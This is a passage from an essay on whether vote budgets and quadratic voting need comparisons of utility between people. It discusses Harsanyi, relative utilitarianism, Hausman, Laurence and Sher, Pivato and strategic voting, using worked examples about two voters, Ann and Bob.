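The difference is small here, but it can change a result. Suppose there are three issues, with stakes of 40, 40 and 40 for Ann and 30, 50 and 0 for Bob. With 100 points, Ann gives the first issue 33 and Bob gives it 37.5, so Bob wins it. With 100 quadratic credits, Ann casts 5.8 votes on it and Bob casts 5.1, so Ann wins. Both vote honestly and have the same preferences under both rules, so the organisers' choice of how to convert credits into votes decides the issue.

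Some claims about vote budgets don't require comparing one person's utility with another's. If Ann and Bob settled both issues by tossing a coin, Ann could expect to gain 100 and Bob 6. With the points ballot, Ann gets the park, worth 100 to her, and Bob gets the school, worth 10 to him. Bob is better off on his own scale and Ann is no worse off on hers, so the budget improves on coin tosses. No comparison is needed for Casella's committee of two either, since both members could expect to gain from storable votes. But when a permanent minority wins a decision it would have lost under majority rule, the majority loses something, and justifying that loss requires either a comparison of the two sides' stakes or an argument from fairness.

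### Harsanyi's impartial observer

The economist John Harsanyi defended comparing utility between people in two papers, in 1953 and 1955. He asked how someone would choose between two societies if they had an equal chance of being each member. A rational chooser, he argued, would pick the society with the higher average utility. In the town, the chooser has an equal chance of being Ann, with her tastes, or Bob, with his. The decision about the school should favor Ann if getting her way as Ann would be a bigger gain than getting his way as Bob.

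To answer, the chooser needs a preference between being Ann with the school and being Bob with the school. Harsanyi thought such preferences could rest on evidence. He argued that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone, despite differences in biology, upbringing and experience, so we can work out how we would feel with someone else's history. In reply to Robbins's visitor, he argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant way, we have no reason to suppose a hidden difference in their feelings, just as we would not suppose a hidden difference between two objects that respond identically to every test.

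This is a good reply to the visitor, who offered no evidence for his extraordinary claim. Ann and Bob are a harder case because they behave differently. Only one of them cares equally about two things, and a theory of shared human psychology would have to explain how strong each one's feelings are.

*Fair Utilitarianism*, by Fleurbaey and Zuber, identifies a further assumption, that everyone who imagines being other people in this way will arrive at the same preferences. Philosophers and economists have disputed this a good deal. If one observer would rather be Ann with the school and another would rather be Bob with it, Harsanyi's method gives two answers. Sevilla objects that the approach assumes perfect sympathy, when the original problem was that nobody has direct access to another person's mind. He suggests instead that a brain scanner could in principle compare two people, if an attitude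 such as being satisfied with one's life always corresponds to the same type of brain state. But he leaves open whether anyone has a single overall attitude to their life whose strength would measure their well-being.

In the 1955 paper, Harsanyi also proved a theorem that does not use the observer. Suppose each person's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, society's preferences do too, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is. Then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. For Ann and Bob, the sum is a times Ann's utility plus b times Bob's. The theorem is a strong argument for adding utilities, but it does not determine a and b, which set the exchange rate between Ann's utility and Bob's.

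### Scales from zero to one

One way to settle the weights is to set each person's utility at 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best, then add the utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, show that this is the only method that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms. They mainly remove the part of the independence condition that made society's preferences insensitive to how strongly people feel. They do this because, as they explain at the start of the paper, we can't judge that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x without looking at how both of them compare x and y with other options.

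Relative utilitarianism closely fits the points ballot. Bob's worst outcome, losing both issues, is 0 and his best, winning both, is 1, so winning only the school puts him at 0.83 and winning only the park puts him at 0.17. Ann's figures are both 0.5. When a voter's gains add up across issues, honest points are relative utilities multiplied by 100.

Six earlier papers had derived the method from various axioms before Karni and Weymark added another derivation. They start from Harsanyi's axioms and add an impartiality condition for cases where two people have conflicting preferences of equal strength and everybody else is indifferent. Because the result is the scale from 0 to 1, equal strength must mean equal shares of the distance between each person's own worst and best outcomes. Anyone who doubts that this distance is as big for Bob as for Ann will doubt the impartiality condition for the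 same reason.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman offers an argument for this scale that makes no appeal to fairness, and then uses the scale to attack the theory behind it. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, considers the view that a person's welfare consists in how far the world matches their preferences, whatever they happen to feel. On that view, he argues, two people who both have their worst outcome must be equally badly off. Neither has any preference satisfied, and to say that one of them is lower brings in some other idea of welfare. The same holds at the top. So if preferences have a highest and a lowest point, and lotteries can measure the distances between them, the zero-one scale is the only correct one. (If all we know is the order of each person's preferences, Hausman thinks that comparisons anywhere between top and bottom are impossible.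 Robbins was right about that, in his view, but not because other minds are hidden.)

Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived of, so he notes that people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off, because their actual lives fall further below the best they have imagined, while people who are good at imagining misery count as better off. Most of us don't believe this, and Hausman concludes that welfare is something other than the satisfaction of preferences. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, Ruth Weintraub argues that Hausman doesn't show that the zero-one scale is the only way to compare preferences. She also argues that if a theory of welfare must fail whenever it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories would fail too.

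Sevilla gives a simpler argument against the scale. John has the best outcome he could choose but is deeply depressed, while someone else has their best outcome and is happy. The zero-one rule treats them as equally well off, which is plausible only if depression doesn't affect how well a life goes.

Another difficulty is that a ballot's scale covers only the decisions on it. Suppose the town adds a housing law that matters 188 to Bob and nothing to Ann. Bob's stakes now total 200, so he gives 5 points to the school, 1 to the park and 94 to housing. Ann still gives 50 to each of her two issues and wins both. The exchange rate between them has fallen from 16.7 to 1 because the town added an issue. A scale that covered their whole lives would not change when the ballot did, but no ballot could include everything that matters to a voter.

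### Budgets as equal shares of influence

The points may not need to measure well-being at all. Some defenders of equal budgets think that a budget expresses the political equality of citizens, as one vote per person does. People don't usually assume that two ballots in an ordinary election stand for equal amounts of satisfaction. A budget also gives people equal influence, but lets them decide where to use it.

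Ben Laurence and Itai Sher provide the best argument for this view in a 2017 ethical analysis of quadratic voting. They hold that major public decisions must be legitimate as well as beneficial, which requires that citizens have a say and an equal opportunity to influence the outcome. They compare this to joint ownership, where one owner's claim to care more about an object is irrelevant because both own it equally. Equal opportunity does not require equal use, however. If Ann and Bob are equally rich and Ann buys more votes because she cares more, Bob cannot complain, since he could have bought as many. Laurence and Sher think that quadratic voting with artificial money is promising and deserves more study. They liken spending credits across several issues to two joint owners negotiating how to divide a collection of objects.

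This defence doesn't need an exchange rate, so Robbins's objection doesn't apply to it. But the organisers can no longer present the totals as evidence that a decision did more good than harm. Casella and Sanchez's figures for the share of surplus in California came from adding up points, and every respondent had received the same number of them. If the points express only equality, those figures show how far the results satisfied people's own priorities, weighted equally, but not how much better off Californians would have been.

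People can also object that an equal budget does not give an equal opportunity to someone with a lot at stake in every decision. One vote per person has the same drawback, and Laurence and Sher admit that even majority rule may fail to give members of a persistent minority an equal opportunity.

### Do money prices solve the problem?

The amount a person would pay may reflect wealth as much as feeling, so money may not supply the common unit that points lack. If Ann would pay $100 for the school and Bob $10, we can add the two figures, but Ann may offer more partly because she is richer.

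Laurence and Sher distinguish a voter's gain in well-being from their willingness to pay. Let u be the well-being that a voter gains from a decision and b the well-being that one more dollar would bring them. The voter will pay up to u/b dollars for the decision, and under quadratic voting buys votes in proportion to that amount. A richer voter with the same u buys more votes because their b is smaller.

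How much this matters depends on whether rich and poor disagree. If every opinion is equally common in both groups, then within each group votes are proportional to the well-being at stake, both groups support the same side, and the better option wins. Laurence and Sher show the rule can fail when rich and poor disagree. Suppose a town has 20 rich and 80 poor residents, and a dollar matters ten times as much to the poor. A new clinic would reduce each rich resident's well-being by 1 unit. The table shows the result for different gains to each poor resident, omitting the multiplier common to all votes.

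| Gain to each poor resident | Total gain and total loss | Majority rule | Votes bought with money, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 and 20 | Passes, wrongly | 0.8 to 20: fails |
| 1 | 80 and 20 | Passes | 8 to 20: fails, wrongly |
| 3 | 240 and 20 | Passes | 24 to 20: passes |

Majority rule chooses the wrong option when each poor resident gains less than a quarter of a unit, and voting with bought votes does so when the gain is between a quarter and two and a half units. Laurence and Sher also prove that no pricing rule based only on the number of votes can always select the option with the greater total well-being. A discount for poorer voters could do so in theory, but the organisers would have to know what a dollar is worth to each voter, which Laurence and Sher regard as largely a value judgement.

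This criticism of money relies on the assumption that Robbins attacked, that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Someone who accepts his argument can't say that quadratic voting gives the rich more than their share of well-being, or that the side with more dollars would gain more well-being. They can say only that the winners would be willing to pay more than the losers, so the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. Laurence and Sher reply that voters should judge a decision by what will happen, and compensation usually isn't paid. Voting on the compensation under the same rule wouldn't secure it either, because a transfer of a million dollars is worth a million to the losers and costs the winners a million, so the two sides would deadlock.

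Laurence and Sher report a different defence by Weyl. If a country's tax system already strikes the best balance between equality and incentives, an extra dollar does about as much good in anyone's hands. A rich person enjoys it less, but the chance of earning it encourages people to work and pay taxes that help the poor. Willingness to pay would then be a fair guide to well-being. Laurence and Sher doubt that any country is close enough to such a tax system, or that the argument covers decisions with large effects. They add that a voting rule has to work in bad times too.

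Pivato (2011), in *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods*, tries to correct for wealth without knowing what is in any voter's mind. He writes about decisions on things like parks and festivals, which affect people's lives more than their incomes. A voter may bid a lot because she is rich, because she cares little for possessions, or because she has strong political views, and he thinks it is impossible to separate these effects for one person. He considers only the influence of wealth unfair. He notes that in 2007 a tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income, so if bids were proportional to income, that tenth could effectively control the result.

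His solution is for the organisers to sort voters by wealth, hold a long series of referendums and adjust each group's fee after every vote. If one group has had more influence than average, its fee goes up, until all the groups have about the same influence per person. Voters whose bids change the result face a small chance of paying a fixed fee, instead of a guaranteed payment of varying size, so that their expected loss of well-being rises in proportion to the harm their bid does to others. Within a group, people who care more still have more influence.

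Pivato assumes for this purpose that political feelings are on average as strong among the rich as among the poor, which is a comparison between people made for groups instead of individuals. If buses and clinics matter more to poorer residents, their high bids will reflect how much they care, but the rule will raise their fee until the difference disappears. An equal budget also removes differences in overall intensity between individuals.

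### Honest ballots and strategic ones

Suppose a researcher knew exactly what every voter believed about the odds on each decision and divided those beliefs out of the quadratic ballots. She would recover the ratios of 100 to 100 for Ann and 10 to 2 for Bob. Lotteries could have given her the same ratios, and she would still have no way to compare Ann's utility with Bob's.

Strategic voting makes ballots harder to interpret, and the lack of an exchange rate between people's utilities makes it harder to say whether the strategy did any harm. In the earlier points ballot, suppose Ann wrongly believes she has no chance of winning the park. She puts all 100 points on the school and wins it by 100 to 83, while Bob wins the park by 17 to 0. Ann still gains 100, but Bob's gain falls from 10 to 2. We can call this result worse without comparing Ann's gains with Bob's, because Bob is worse off and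 Ann is no better off.

Now suppose the park is worth only 60 to Ann. Her honest ballot is 62.5 for the school and 37.5 for the park, so Bob wins the school, Ann wins the park, and they gain 10 and 60. If Ann guesses how Bob will vote and puts everything on the school, she gains 100 and he gains 2. She gets 40 more of her units than she would by voting honestly, and he loses 8 of his. Her misleading ballot increases total well-being if one of Bob's units is worth less than five of Ann's, and reduces it if one is worth more. The ballots, honest or strategic, don't show which is true.

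Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (2015), argues that voting theory can legitimately compare different people's utilities, and that economists should judge voting rules by the well-being they produce when people vote as they really do. By that standard, he finds strategic voting beneficial. He also criticizes Arrow's approach of testing rules against conditions, because once voters act strategically, every condition that distinguishes one rule from another fails. His favorable view of strategic voting depends on adding up different people's utilities. Someone who rejects such sums can still object to Ann's mistake about the park, but can't say whether her successful strategy did more good than harm.
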